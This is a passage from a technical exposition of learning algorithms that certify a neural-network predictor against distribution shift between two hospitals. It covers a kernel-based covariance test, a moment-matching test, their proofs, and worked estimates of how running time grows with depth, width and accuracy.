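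Step 5 is a generalised eigenvalue problem, which standard software solves in two stages. The learner first looks for a vector a with aᵀΦ̂a = 0 but aᵀΦ̂′a > 0. Such a vector is a combination of features that is zero for all of A's verification patients but not for all of B's. If one exists, the ratio is unbounded and the learner rejects. Otherwise, the learner rescales the features so that every remaining direction has a mean square of 1 at A. The largest eigenvalue of B's rescaled matrix is then ρ.

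### A test on two features

Suppose there are only two features and the matrices are

Φ = diag(1, 0.01) and Φ′ = diag(1.02, 0.05),

where diag lists the entries on the diagonal and all the others are zero. The features' mean squares are therefore 1 and 0.01 at A, and 1.02 and 0.05 at B. No entry differs by more than 0.04, so a test that tolerated differences of up to 0.05 would accept.

The ratios are 1.02/1 = 1.02 and 0.05/0.01 = 5. The learner multiplies the second feature by 10, which turns A's matrix into the identity and B's into diag(1.02, 5). The largest ratio is ρ = 5, so the learner rejects.

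It is right to do so. In the earlier example with three networks, the fitted predictor and the second network could differ by as much as 0.22 in root mean square at hospital A. If they differ by that much, and only in the coefficient of the small feature, they differ by 0.22·√5 ≈ 0.49 at B. The second network's error at B was 0.15, so the fitted predictor's error could be as high as 0.15 + 0.49 = 0.64, while the guarantee allows only 0.37 + ε. Hospital A has too few patients with large values of this feature to determine its coefficient well, and the feature matters more at B.

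A test on the differences between entries would be adequate if the coefficients had a known limit. A difference of 0.04 in the second entry changes the mean square by 0.04·a₂², which is small when a₂ is small. But the bound B on the norm does not limit the coefficients of the reference features. Take the kernel 1 + zx again, with reference patients at z = 0.50 and z = 0.51. The coefficients 100 and −100 give the predictor

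100·(1 + 0.50x) − 100·(1 + 0.51x) = −x.

Its squared norm is 1, but its squared coefficients sum to 20,000. The more similar the two patients are, the larger the coefficients can be without raising the norm. A bound on the ratio avoids this problem because multiplying a by 100 multiplies both mean squares by the same amount.

The learner must also check combinations of features, because a combination can have a larger mean square at B than at A even when no single feature does. Suppose the features are the constant 1 and a single input x. At A, x has mean 0 and mean square 1. B treats a narrower group, for whom x has mean 0.5 and mean square 0.5. The ratio of B's mean square to A's is 1 for the constant and 0.5 for x. But 1 + 0.62x has a mean square of about 1.38 at A and 1.81 at B, and the learner rejects because this ratio is 1.31.

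In practice the threshold is far stricter than these examples suggest. For a single ReLU on the unit ball with ε = 0.01, the degree is 14, A is 15 and B is about 4 × 10⁹. This makes τ about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷, so 1 + τ rounds to 1 in double-precision arithmetic.

### Why an accepted predictor meets the bound

The soundness proof connects the error of h at hospital B, which nobody can measure, to the error of p̂ on A's reference examples, which the learner has minimised. Let p* be the polynomial that approximates f*, and let p̃* be the kernel predictor that the representer theorem gives for p* on the reference patients in S and S′. The learner never finds p̃*, but the proof only requires that it exists.

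Here ‖g‖ with a subscript is the root mean square of g over a sample or distribution, error_S is the root mean squared error on S, and cl denotes clipping. If the learner accepts, the following inequalities hold simultaneously with high probability.

| | Inequality | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | error_D′(h) ≤ error_D′(f*) + ‖h − cl(f*)‖_D′ | Triangle inequality |
| 2 | ‖h − cl(f*)‖_D′ ≤ ‖h − cl(f*)‖_S′ + 0.1ε | Sampling error |
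| 3 | ‖h − cl(f*)‖_S′ ≤ ‖h − cl(p̃*)‖_S′ + 1.5ε | p̃* is close to f* on S′ |
| 4 | ‖h − cl(p̃*)‖_S′ ≤ ‖h − cl(p̃*)‖_V′ + 0.2ε | Sampling error, from S′ to D′ and from D′ to V′ |
| 5 | ‖h − cl(p̃*)‖_V′ ≤ ‖p̂ − p̃*‖_V′ | Clipping never moves two values apart |
| 6 | ‖p̂ − p̃*‖_V′ ≤ ‖p̂ − p̃*‖_V + 0.3ε | The test accepted |
| 7 | ‖p̂ − p̃*‖_V ≤ ‖p̂ − p̃*‖_S + 0.2ε | Sampling error |
| 8 | ‖p̂ − p̃*‖_S ≤ error_S(p̂) + error_S(f*) + 1.5ε | Triangle inequality, and p̃* is close to f* on S |
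| 9 | error_S(p̂) ≤ opt + 1.1ε | p̂ is the best fit on S |
| 10 | error_S(f*) ≤ error_D(f*) + 0.1ε | Sampling error |

The multiples of ε add up to 5ε. The other terms are opt, error_D(f*) and error_D′(f*). Since the last two add up to λ, the result is

error_D′(h) ≤ opt + λ + 5ε.

Running the algorithm with ε/5 in place of ε gives the bound in the definition of TDS learning.

The unlabelled test contributes only line 6. The difference p̂ − p̃* is linear in the reference features, so if its coefficient vector is a, its mean square is aᵀΦ̂a on V and aᵀΦ̂′a on V′. If the test accepts, the mean square on V′ is at most 1 + τ times the mean square on V. Neither predictor exceeds √(AB) in absolute value inside the ball, so their root mean squared difference is at most 2√(AB) on V, and it grows by at most √τ·2√(AB) = √(4/50)·ε ≈ 0.28ε from V to V′. Because p̃* is unknown, the learner has to check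 every vector a, including many unrelated to f*, and may reject because of growth in a harmless direction.

This step is wasteful because it uses √(1 + τ) ≤ 1 + √τ, although √(1 + τ) is also at most 1 + τ/2, a much tighter bound when τ is small. With the tighter bound, the growth is at most τ·√(AB), so a threshold of τ = 0.3ε/√(AB) would be enough. For the single ReLU with ε = 0.01, this threshold is about 10⁻⁸ instead of 3 × 10⁻¹⁷.

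The proof uses the reference sample S′ because the representer theorem makes p̃* close to f* only at the reference patients. But p̃* depends on S′, so in line 4 its distance from h on S′ might not be typical of B's patients. The proof therefore uses a bound that holds simultaneously for every kernel predictor with squared norm at most B. The number of records this requires depends on A, B and M, but not on the number of monomials.

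Clipping is necessary because D′ is unrestricted. A few of B's patients may lie outside the ball without appearing in either sample, and an unclipped polynomial could be enormous there. After clipping, h and f* differ by at most 2M on any patient, so patients too rare to appear in the samples have little effect on the mean square. A has no patients outside the ball, so lines 7 and 8 can use the unclipped predictors.

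For line 9, let f_opt be the network with the lowest error at A. Its error on S is at most opt + 0.1ε, and replacing it with its approximating polynomial adds at most ε. By the representer theorem, some kernel predictor over the patients in S matches that polynomial on S and has a squared norm of at most B. This predictor was among the candidates in the least-squares fit, so p̂ does at least as well on S.

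Chandrasekaran and colleagues allow 1.5ε for the distance between f* and p̃* on each reference sample because they bound only the average over the two samples. If the average squared distance is ε², it could reach 2ε² on one sample, which gives a distance of √2ε, just below 1.5ε. But dropping the perpendicular part leaves p̃* equal to p* at every reference patient, so ε is enough on each sample and the total could be 4ε.

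### Why identical hospitals pass

Completeness requires the learner to accept, with probability at least 1 − δ, when D_x and D′_x are the same. In that case Φ̂ and Φ̂′ are two estimates of one matrix Φ, computed from different patients. They won't be equal, so the learner needs enough verification records to keep the largest ratio between them below 1 + τ. This bound has to hold in every direction, including those in which the features hardly vary.

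This requires an assumption about A's patients. Suppose one of the features is 1 for one patient in a million and 0 for everyone else. If we sample a million patients from each of two identical hospitals, we expect one such patient in each sample, but in about 35% of runs B's sample contains more of them than A's. If B has two and A has one, the ratio for this feature alone is 2. If B has any and A has none, it is infinite. The learner then rejects even though nothing has shifted.

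Hypercontractivity limits how much of a polynomial's mean square can come from such rare patients. A distribution is C-hypercontractive if, for every degree ℓ, every polynomial p of that degree and every whole number q,

E[p(x)^(2q)] ≤ (Cq)^(2ℓq)·(E[p(x)²])^q.

For q = 2, this bounds the average fourth power by a multiple of the square of the mean square. The multiple is 3 for a mean-zero Gaussian variable and a million for the one-in-a-million feature. A distribution with that feature can still be hypercontractive, but only with a large C, and the number of verification records grows with C. Chandrasekaran and colleagues point out that log-concave distributions and the uniform distribution over the corners of a cube are hypercontractive for some constant C. Log-concave distributions include the uniform distribution over a ball.

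The proof relies on a spectral concentration lemma, which Chandrasekaran and colleagues adapted from *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024). Suppose there are n features and the learner draws

N ≥ (64·C·n²/η²)·(4C·log₂(4/δ))^(4ℓ+1)

records, for some η between 0 and 1. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, aᵀΦ̂a is between (1 − η)·aᵀΦa and (1 + η)·aᵀΦa for every vector a at once.

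To prove it, first rescale the features so that every direction has a mean square of 1. Directions in which Φ is zero need no attention, because the corresponding combination of features is zero for almost every patient and so contributes nothing to any sample. After rescaling, it is enough to show that the squared errors in the n² entries of the estimated matrix add up to at most η². Each entry is an average of N independent products of two features. A standard inequality bounds the high moments of such an average by the moments of a single product, and hypercontractivity bounds those. Taking moments of order 2q with q = log₂(4/δ), the probability of failure is at most

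4·(16·n²·q·(4Cq)^(4ℓ)/(N·η²))^q.

The lemma's N makes the quantity in brackets at most ½, and 4·(½)^q = δ.

The kernel test uses n = 2m and η = τ/4. Both estimates are then within a factor of 1 ± τ/4 of the true matrix, so their ratio is at most (1 + τ/4)/(1 − τ/4), which is below 1 + τ.

Ignoring factors that depend on C, ℓ and δ, the published algorithm sets N proportional to m²·AB/ε⁴. But the lemma requires N to scale with 1/τ², which is proportional to (AB)²/ε⁴ when τ = ε²/(50AB), so the stated N seems too small by a factor of AB. This doesn't affect whether the running time is polynomial. The looser threshold τ = 0.3ε/√(AB) would remove the problem, since 1/τ² would then be proportional to AB/ε².

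The lemma also assumes that the features are fixed before the learner draws the records. The reference patients define the features, so the learner can't reuse those patients for verification. If it did, it would reject every time, even if the hospitals were identical. There are 2m features but only m reference patients from A, so in general some combination of features is 0 at all of A's reference patients and 1 at one of B's, which would make the ratio infinite.

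Only the completeness proof uses hypercontractivity. If A's patients violate this assumption, the learner may reject unnecessarily, but any predictor it accepts still satisfies the bound.

### The theorem, and sigmoid networks

Chandrasekaran and colleagues state the result for any class of functions and any kernel that meet three conditions.

- For every function in the class, some vector v with ⟨v, v⟩ ≤ B gives values ⟨v, ψ(x)⟩ within ε of the function throughout the ball of radius R, where ψ is the kernel's feature map, ε is between 0 and 1, and B and R are at least 1.
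- The training inputs lie in the ball, and their distribution is hypercontractive with constants C ≥ 1 and ℓ ≥ 1 for all functions of the form ⟨v, ψ(x)⟩.
- All training and test outcomes lie between −M and M, for some M ≥ 1.

Under these conditions, their Theorem 3.6 states that Algorithm 1 is a TDS learner for the class with excess error 5ε and failure probability δ. If one evaluation of the kernel takes time T, the running time is

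O(T)·poly(d, 1/ε, (log(1/δ))^ℓ, A, B, C^ℓ, 2^ℓ, M),

where poly stands for some polynomial in the listed quantities. The number of monomials does not appear. Most of the work is in computing and comparing matrices of size 2m, and m itself is of order (ABM)⁴·log(1/δ)/ε⁴. The factor 1/ε⁴ comes from the square root in the definition of error. For a root mean square to be accurate to 0.1ε, the mean square has to be accurate to about 0.01ε². Since the sampling error of an average shrinks like one over the square root of the number of records, reaching an accuracy of order ε² takes of order 1/ε⁴ records.

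The theorem applies to a network class once A, B and ℓ are known. For networks with one hidden layer of sigmoids, if R and the lengths of the first-layer weight vectors are bounded by constants, ℓ grows only like log(W/ε), and A and B grow at most polynomially in W/ε. The factors C^ℓ and 2^ℓ are then also polynomial in W/ε. For example, if C = 4 and ℓ rises by 1 each time ε halves, C^ℓ quadruples each time and so grows like 1/ε².

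Chandrasekaran and colleagues conclude that Algorithm 1 learns these networks with excess error ε and failure probability 0.1, using time and samples polynomial in d, 1/ε, W and M. The training distribution must be hypercontractive for some fixed C, but the test inputs can have any distribution. The number of hidden units affects the time and sample bounds only through W, the sum of the absolute values of the output weights, so the bounds are the same for 1,000 units with output weights of 0.03 as for 30 units with output weights of 1.

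The failure probability δ is fixed at 0.1 because the running time contains log(1/δ) raised to the power ℓ. For a fixed δ, this term is a constant raised to the power log(W/ε), which is polynomial in W/ε. The exponent of that polynomial grows slowly as δ shrinks.

Goel and colleagues had already shown how to learn one-hidden-layer sigmoid networks in polynomial time when the inputs are bounded and there is no distribution shift. The certified version also runs in polynomial time, but it requires the training inputs to be hypercontractive as well.

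## The moment test for unbounded inputs

The kernel test requires all of hospital A's records to lie in a ball of known radius. Many common distributions don't satisfy this. A Gaussian, for example, allows inputs of any size. For unbounded inputs, Chandrasekaran and colleagues give a second algorithm, which compares the moments of the two hospitals' records directly.

### Why kernels no longer save work

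The kernel test saves work only if it needs far fewer reference patients than there are monomials, and the number it needs grows with A, the largest value of K(x, x).

Suppose a record has 100 inputs, each an independent standard Gaussian. Its squared length is typically about 100, so at degree 10 the kernel value K(x, x) is about 100¹⁰ = 10²⁰. But 100 inputs have only about 4.7 × 10¹³ distinct monomials of degree up to 10, so the learner would need more reference patients than there are monomials. Rescaling the inputs doesn't help, because shrinking them lowers A but requires larger first-layer weights, which can raise the norm bound on the polynomials by as much.

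The moment test is an older alternative to the kernel test. In *A Moment-Matching Approach to Testable Learning* (2022), Gollakota, Klivans and Kothari studied learning without distribution shift, where the data may not follow the distribution that a learner's guarantee assumes. They showed that a pair of polynomials that closely sandwiches a classifier under one distribution also does so under any distribution with nearly the same moments. Klivans and colleagues then used moment matching to compare training and test inputs.

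### The algorithm in order

In Algorithm 2, ℓ is the degree of the polynomials that approximate the networks, and b is a bound on their coefficients. The algorithm sets ε′ = ε/11 and t = 2·log(2M/ε′), where the outcomes lie between −M and M. The parameter t is a moment parameter, not the depth of the network.

1. The learner draws labelled records from A (the set S) and unlabelled records from B (the set S′).
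2. For every product of inputs of total degree up to 2·max(ℓ, t), it computes the average over S′.
3. It compares each average with the corresponding moment of D_x and rejects if any gap exceeds Δ = ε′²/(4b²·d^(2ℓt)).
4. Otherwise, it fits a polynomial p̂ of degree at most ℓ to the outcomes in S by least squares, with no coefficient larger than b in absolute value.
5. It accepts and outputs h, which is p̂ with its values clipped to the range from −M to M.

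Step 3 uses the exact moments of D_x. Klivans and colleagues could calculate these because they assumed a known training distribution, such as a standard Gaussian. Chandrasekaran and colleagues allow a whole family of distributions, so in practice the learner has to estimate the moments from A's records. They prove that

N = (1/Δ²)·(Cc)^(4ℓ)·ℓ^(8ℓ+1)·(log(20d/δ))^(4ℓ+1)

records are enough to estimate every moment up to order 2ℓ to within Δ, with probability at least 1 − δ. Here C depends on the distribution and c is a fixed constant.

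With a small change, the algorithm can work with estimates of A's moments. The learner estimates them to within Δ/3 and rejects when a gap exceeds 2Δ/3. If it accepts, B's sample moments are within Δ of A's true moments. If the hospitals are identical and B's sample is large enough for the same accuracy, no gap exceeds 2Δ/3 and the learner accepts, as completeness requires.

### The transfer lemma

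The squared difference of two polynomials is a polynomial, so its average depends only on the moments of the input. For example, suppose two polynomials in one input differ by 3 − 2x. Their squared difference is 9 − 12x + 4x². If E[x] and E[x²] each differ by at most 0.001 between the hospitals, the mean squared difference changes by at most (12 + 4)·0.001 = 0.016.

The transfer lemma is the general version. Let p₁ and p₂ have degree at most ℓ and coefficients of at most b in absolute value, and let every moment of a sample up to order 2ℓ be within Δ of the corresponding moment of D_x. Then the average of (p₁ − p₂)² over the sample is within

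4b²·d^(2ℓ)·Δ

of its average under D_x. The coefficients of p₁ − p₂ are at most 2b, so each product of two of them is at most 4b². There are about d^(2ℓ) such products, and each multiplies a moment that is off by at most Δ.

The kernel test had to compare ratios because the coefficients of the reference features had no limit. In Algorithm 2, the limit b makes it sufficient to test absolute differences, but b is so large that Δ has to be tiny.

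Klivans and colleagues point out that the lemma has no counterpart for the mean absolute difference, because an absolute value is not a polynomial. For example, suppose x is 1 or −1 with equal probability at hospital A. At hospital B, x is 0 half the time and √2 or −√2 a quarter of the time each. The first three moments are the same at both hospitals, so the mean square of x is 1 at both. But the mean of |x| is 1 at A and about 0.71 at B.

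### Where the approximation fails

The transfer lemma applies to polynomials, so we approximate each network f with a polynomial p. Each network is a function of k weighted sums of its inputs, so f(x) = g(Wx). Here W is a matrix with k orthonormal rows, not the weight bound. The polynomial p is within ε of f whenever ‖Wx‖ ≤ R, which is a much weaker condition than requiring ‖x‖ ≤ R for the whole record x. With 100 standard Gaussian inputs and k = 5, ‖x‖ is typically about 10, while ‖Wx‖ is about 2.2.

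Outside the ball, p can grow very quickly. If r is the largest absolute value of f inside the ball, Chandrasekaran and colleagues show that

|p(x)| ≤ (r + ε)·(2(k + ℓ))^(3ℓ)·k^(ℓ/2)·(‖Wx‖/R)^ℓ whenever ‖Wx‖ ≥ R.

The factor (‖Wx‖/R)^ℓ comes from the highest-degree terms, and the factors before it bound the sum of the coefficients. For example, a Chebyshev polynomial of degree 10 stays between −1 and 1 on its interval but reaches 262,087 at twice that interval's radius.

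The proof therefore needs to show that patients outside the ball contribute little to the mean squared error. It uses a different argument for each hospital, because the learner assumes that extreme values are rare at A but has no prior information about B's inputs.

### Outside the ball at hospital B

After clipping, the network f* that attains λ and its polynomial p* differ by at most 2M on any patient, so the patients outside the ball add at most 4M² times their share of the sample to the mean squared difference at B.

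The matched moments limit this share. By Markov's inequality,

share of S′ with ‖Wx‖ > R ≤ E_S′[‖Wx‖^(2t)] / R^(2t).

The numerator is the average of a polynomial of degree 2t, so matching the moments up to order 2t keeps it close to the same average at A. The algorithm therefore has to check moments up to order 2·max(ℓ, t), not just 2ℓ. The learner doesn't know W, since W belongs to f*, but matching all the moments controls the numerator for every W at once.

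For example, suppose k = 1, M = 1 and R = 10, and A's inputs are standard Gaussian. If only the second moments match, at most 1/100 of B's patients are outside the ball. These patients could add up to 0.04 to the mean squared difference, or 0.2 in root mean square. If the 20th moments also match (654,729,075 for a standard Gaussian), the share outside the ball is at most about 6.5 × 10⁻¹², and these patients could add up to about 0.000005 in root mean square.

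In general, t of order log(M/ε) and R at least of order k·log(M/ε) suffice. The published proof bounds the contribution by 4M² times the square root of the share, although the square root is unnecessary.

### Outside the ball at hospital A

The same argument doesn't work at A because the least-squares fit and the transfer lemma both compare unclipped polynomials. The proof has to bound the average of p*(x)² over patients outside the ball, where p* may be very large, and do the same for the polynomial that approximates the network with the lowest error at A.

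This is where the assumption that D_x is strictly subexponential comes in. For some constants C > 0 and 0 < γ ≤ 1, and in every direction w of length 1,

Pr[|w·x| > s] ≤ exp(−C·s^(1+γ)) for all s ≥ 0.

A Gaussian satisfies this condition with γ = 1. The two-sided exponential distribution, for which Pr[|x| > s] = exp(−s), has γ = 0 and does not satisfy it. The inputs may depend on one another in any way.

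The Chebyshev polynomial of degree 10 on the interval from −5 to 5 shows how much the difference matters. Under a standard Gaussian, an input falls beyond ±10 with probability about 10⁻²³, so these inputs add only about 10⁻¹² to the polynomial's mean square. All the inputs outside the interval together add about 0.001. Under the two-sided exponential distribution, an input falls beyond ±10 with probability about 0.000045. The polynomial's square is at least 6.9 × 10¹⁰ there, so these inputs add more than 3 million to the mean square.

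The general argument applies the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to separate the size of the polynomial from the rarity of the patients:

E_S[p*(x)²; ‖Wx‖ > R] ≤ √( E_S[p*(x)⁴] · Pr_S[‖Wx‖ > R] ).

The average of p*⁴ is at most (r + ε)⁴·(2kℓ)^(cℓ) for some constant c. If ‖Wx‖ exceeds R, at least one of its k coordinates must be large, so the tail assumption bounds the probability by about 2k·exp(−(R/k)^(1+γ)), plus a sampling error. Ignoring the sampling error and constant factors, the product under the square root is at most

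(r + ε)⁴·exp(c·ℓ·log(2kℓ) − (R/k)^(1+γ)).

A ball of larger radius R leaves fewer patients outside, but it requires a polynomial of higher degree ℓ, which grows faster outside the ball. For the networks in the class, ℓ is at most R·log R·g(ε), where g(ε) depends on the class and the accuracy but not on R. For a fixed class and accuracy, the positive part of the exponent is then of order R·(log R)², while the negative part is of order R^(1+γ). For any γ above 0, the negative part eventually dominates, so a large enough R makes the expression as small as desired.

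If ℓ grew like R², the positive part would be at least of order R², and even Gaussian tails would not be enough. This is why the polynomials for sigmoid networks needed a degree almost linear in R.

When γ is small, R has to be very large for the tail term to dominate. With every constant set to 1, the tail term is larger when R^(1+γ) exceeds R·(ln R)². For γ = 1, this holds at every radius. For γ = ½, the tail term stays larger only beyond a radius of about 5,500, and for γ = ¼ only beyond about 2 × 10¹¹.

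### Exponential tails

At γ = 0, the negative part of the exponent is proportional to R while the positive part is of order R·(log R)², so increasing R makes the bound worse. Removing the logarithms would not fix this, because g(ε) rises as ε shrinks and would eventually exceed any fixed constant in the tail.

Koehler and Wu (2025), in *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis*, also observe that this approach fails for exponential tails and gives higher degrees than necessary for strictly subexponential ones. For a given degree, they instead take the polynomial with the lowest mean squared error under the input distribution, which avoids the need for a ball. The error of this polynomial is orthogonal to every polynomial of that degree or lower.

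Koehler and Wu then take the Fourier transform of this error, weighted by the input distribution. Because of orthogonality, the transform and its derivatives up to the chosen degree are zero at frequency zero. A smooth function consists mostly of low frequencies, so its mean squared error is small if the transform stays small over those frequencies. If the tails are strictly subexponential, the transform's Taylor series converges at every frequency, which gives the bound directly. If the tails are exponential, the series may converge only near zero, so they use complex analysis to extend the bound beyond that region.

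The degree is much higher in this case. For a function of one input with a bounded derivative of some fixed order, the degree is polynomial in 1/ε under strictly subexponential tails but exponential in a power of 1/ε under exponential tails. Koehler and Wu report that these rates match the known optimal exponents, so a better proof would not remove the gap between them.

The approximation bound alone does not extend Algorithm 2 to exponential tails, because it limits the average error only under A's distribution. The transfer lemma applies only to polynomials, and the difference between a network and a polynomial is not a polynomial, so the lemma doesn't bound the average error under B's distribution.

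### The theorem

Chandrasekaran and colleagues' Theorem 4.6 combines these steps. It applies under four conditions.

- Every network in the class depends on k weighted sums of the inputs and has a uniform approximation, with error ε and radius R, of degree at most ℓ = R·log R·g(ε).
- The absolute values of the networks inside the ball are at most r.
- The training inputs are strictly subexponential with some γ above 0 and at most 1.
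- All training and test outcomes lie between −M and M.

Algorithm 2 is then a TDS learner for the class with excess error 5ε and failure probability δ. Its running time is

poly(d^s, 1/ε, (log(1/δ))^ℓ), where s = (ℓ·log(M/ε))^O(1/γ).

The proof gives a slightly better error, opt + λ + 4ε. It replaces a network with a polynomial three times, once on B's records and twice on A's, and each replacement adds ε. Sampling, the approximate least-squares solution and the patients outside the ball together add 11ε′, which equals ε.

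Since ℓ depends on R, and R must be large enough for the tail to dominate, the proof also gives the exponent in terms of the class, as s = (k·g(ε)·log r·log(M/ε))^O(1/γ). For fixed k, ε, M and γ, the running time is polynomial in the number of inputs, but its degree can be very high. For Lipschitz networks, g(ε) grows like 1/ε, while for sigmoid networks of fixed depth it grows only like a power of log(1/ε).

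Algorithm 2 depends on its tail assumption for both soundness and completeness, whereas the kernel test depended on its assumption about A's inputs only for completeness. If A's inputs have heavier tails than assumed, the learner may accept a predictor whose error at B exceeds the bound.

### How many moments there are

With d inputs, there are (d + 2ℓ choose 2ℓ) moments up to order 2ℓ. The table gives this number, assuming t is no larger than ℓ.

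| Degree ℓ | Highest order | Moments with 10 inputs | Moments with 100 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 66 | 5,151 |
| 2 | 4 | 1,001 | about 4.6 million |
| 5 | 10 | 184,756 | about 4.7 × 10¹³ |
| 10 | 20 | about 30 million | about 3 × 10²² |

Degree 10 is modest, since a polynomial of that degree approximates a single ReLU between −5 and 5 only to within about 0.07. Even at this degree, a computer that calculated a billion moments per second would need more than 900,000 years for 100 inputs, compared with a fraction of a second for 10.

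Even with few moments, the required accuracy would be unattainable in practice. With 100 inputs, one first-layer unit, ℓ = 10, r = M = 1 and ε = 0.2, t is about 10 and the published formula gives a Δ of about 10⁻⁴⁸⁵, which is below the smallest positive number in double-precision arithmetic. The formula is stricter than necessary, because the transfer lemma requires a factor of only d^(2ℓ), not d^(2ℓt). Even with that smaller factor, Δ is about 10⁻¹²⁵, and the number of records needed to estimate a moment grows like 1/Δ². The theorem establishes how the required resources grow, but a hospital could not run the algorithm as published.

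### A single ReLU without distribution shift

If the test data come from the training distribution, the learner can skip the moment test and fit the polynomial. The network with the lowest error at A has an approximating polynomial whose error there is about opt + ε, once R is large enough to control the tail. The least-squares fit does about as well, so its error is close to opt and doesn't involve λ.

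Chandrasekaran and colleagues give a learner for a single ReLU that runs in time d^poly(1/ε) under any strictly subexponential distribution, even with arbitrary noise in the outcomes. Previous learners with similar running times required Gaussian inputs. Statistical-query lower bounds show that this kind of running time is necessary even in the Gaussian case.

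## How the cost grows with depth, width and accuracy

The running time of both algorithms depends mainly on ℓ, the degree of the polynomials that approximate the networks. For inputs in a ball, the running time is polynomial in A, B, C^ℓ and 2^ℓ, and the bounds on A and B can also be exponential in ℓ. For unbounded inputs, the learner compares all moments up to order 2ℓ or higher, and their number grows roughly like d^(2ℓ). Because ℓ is in the exponent in both cases, doubling it roughly squares the running time.

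### The running times

Chandrasekaran and colleagues give running times for four classes of network. Bounded inputs lie in the unit ball. Subgaussian inputs (the case γ = 1) have tails that fall at least as fast as a Gaussian's. The second column gives the degree for bounded inputs when the limits on the weights are constants.

| Class | Degree ℓ | Bounded inputs | Subgaussian inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
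| One hidden layer of sigmoids | log(1/ε) | poly(d, M, 1/ε) | d^poly(k·log(M/ε)) |
| Single ReLU | 1/ε | poly(d, M)·2^O(1/ε) | d^poly(log M/ε) |
| Sigmoid networks of depth t | (log(1/ε))^(t−1) | poly(d, M)·2^O((log(1/ε))^(t−1)) | d^poly(k·log M·(log(1/ε))^(t−1)) |
| Networks with 1-Lipschitz activations | k√k·2^(t−1)/ε | poly(d, M)·2^Õ(k√k·2^(t−1)/ε) | d^poly(k·2^(t−1)·log M/ε) |

Each entry for bounded inputs is essentially 2^ℓ, where ℓ is the degree. With one hidden layer of sigmoids, ℓ is proportional to log(1/ε), so 2^ℓ is a power of 1/ε and the running time is polynomial. With a single ReLU, ℓ is proportional to 1/ε, which gives 2^O(1/ε). In the last row, the bound on B is (k + ℓ)^O(ℓ), slightly more than 2^O(ℓ), and the tilde in Õ hides the extra logarithm. The factor 2^(t−1) is for W = 2 and L = 1, and for other limits it becomes (WL)^(t−1).

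For k = 1 and t = 2, the last row covers single-index models, in which the output is an unknown Lipschitz function of one weighted sum. The bound on B is then 2^O(ℓ), which is no larger, up to constants in the exponent, than the bound when the activation is known to be a ReLU.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues point out that, for bounded inputs, these running times match the best known ones for learning without distribution shift. The exponential growth therefore comes from fitting polynomials to networks, and the test for shift does not make it worse.

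### Accuracy

The next table gives the factor 2^ℓ for bounded inputs, with every hidden constant set to 1 and W = 2 in the last row.

| Class | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoids, one hidden layer | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Sigmoids, two hidden layers | about 2,000 | 2 × 10¹³ | 8 × 10²⁹ |
| Single ReLU | about 1,000 | 10³⁰ | 10³⁰¹ |
| Lipschitz, two hidden layers, k = 1 | 10¹² | 10¹²⁰ | 10¹²⁰⁴ |

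Halving ε doubles the factor for one hidden layer of sigmoids. With two hidden layers, reducing ε from 0.001 to 0.0005 multiplies the factor by about 2 million.

The single ReLU counts as learnable in polynomial time only while the factor 2^(1/ε) is at most a fixed power of d, the number of inputs. This requires ε to be at least a constant times 1/log d. With 1,000 inputs, log₂ d is about 10, so the factor is about d at ε = 0.1 and about d¹⁰ at ε = 0.01. With a million inputs, the factor exceeds d once ε falls below about 0.05.

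Chandrasekaran and colleagues reverse the inequality in this condition in two places, writing ε < 1/log d. Elsewhere, they correctly describe the earlier result of Goel and colleagues as learning a ReLU up to error O(1/log d).

### Depth

For Lipschitz networks, each additional layer multiplies the degree ℓ by WL. With W = 2, L = 1, k = 1 and ε = 0.1, the degree is 20 at depth 2, then 40, 80 and 160 at depths 3, 4 and 5. The factor 2^ℓ in the running time rises from about 10⁶ to 10¹², 10²⁴ and 10⁴⁸. Each added layer squares this factor, so the running time is doubly exponential in the depth.

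Sigmoid networks start from a much lower degree, but each layer multiplies it by about log(1/ε). At ε = 0.001, log₂(1/ε) is about 10, and the factor 2^((log₂ 1/ε)^(t−1)) is about 10³ at t = 2, 10³⁰ at t = 3 and 10²⁹⁸ at t = 4. These figures omit another factor in the degree, W^(t−2)·t^(t−1), which counts as a constant in the table of running times. For W = 2, this omitted factor is 18 at t = 3 and 256 at t = 4.

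At greater depths, the general result for Lipschitz networks can give a better bound for sigmoids than the sigmoid-specific result. A sigmoid has L = ¼, so with W = 2 each layer multiplies the degree in the general result by ½. For a network with one first-layer unit, at ε = 0.001 and t = 4, the general result gives degree 125 and a factor of about 4 × 10³⁷, compared with 10²⁹⁸ from the sigmoid result. With ten first-layer units, the sigmoid result gives the lower degree at t = 4 (about 990 against 3,950), but the general result gives the lower degree at t = 5.

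### Width

For Lipschitz networks, the degree grows with the width k in proportion to k√k. With one hidden layer, W = 2, L = 1 and ε = 0.1, the degree is 20 for one unit, 632 for ten units and 20,000 for 100 units. The bound (k + ℓ)^ℓ on B is about 10^1,800 for ten units and about 10^86,000 for 100 units.

These figures keep W fixed, so the output weights must shrink as the layer gets wider. If each output weight keeps its size instead, W grows in proportion to k and the degree grows like k^2.5.

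For sigmoid networks, k affects the cost only when the inputs are unbounded, because the ball must then be large enough to contain nearly all values of k weighted sums at once.

### Unbounded inputs

For subgaussian inputs, the number of inputs d is the base of the exponential. In the proof of the moment test, the degree is ℓ = R·log R·g(ε), and the tail term (R/k)^(1+γ) has to exceed roughly R·g(ε). Ignoring logarithms, the smallest radius that works gives

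ℓ ≈ (k·g(ε))^(1+1/γ).

For Gaussian tails, ℓ is (k·g(ε))². A single ReLU at ε = 0.1 has g(ε) of about 10, so ℓ is about 100. With 100 inputs, d^ℓ is then about 10²⁰⁰, compared with about 1,000 for the corresponding factor with bounded inputs. With heavier tails (γ = ½), ℓ rises to about 1,000 and d^ℓ to about 10²⁰⁰⁰.

For one hidden layer of sigmoids, g(ε) is about log₂(W/ε), which is 4.3 for W = 2 and ε = 0.1. Going from one unit to ten raises ℓ from about 19 to about 1,870, and d^ℓ from about 10³⁷ to about 10³⁷⁰⁰. In this setting, a modest number of sigmoids requires far more resources than one ReLU.

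### Polynomial time in numbers

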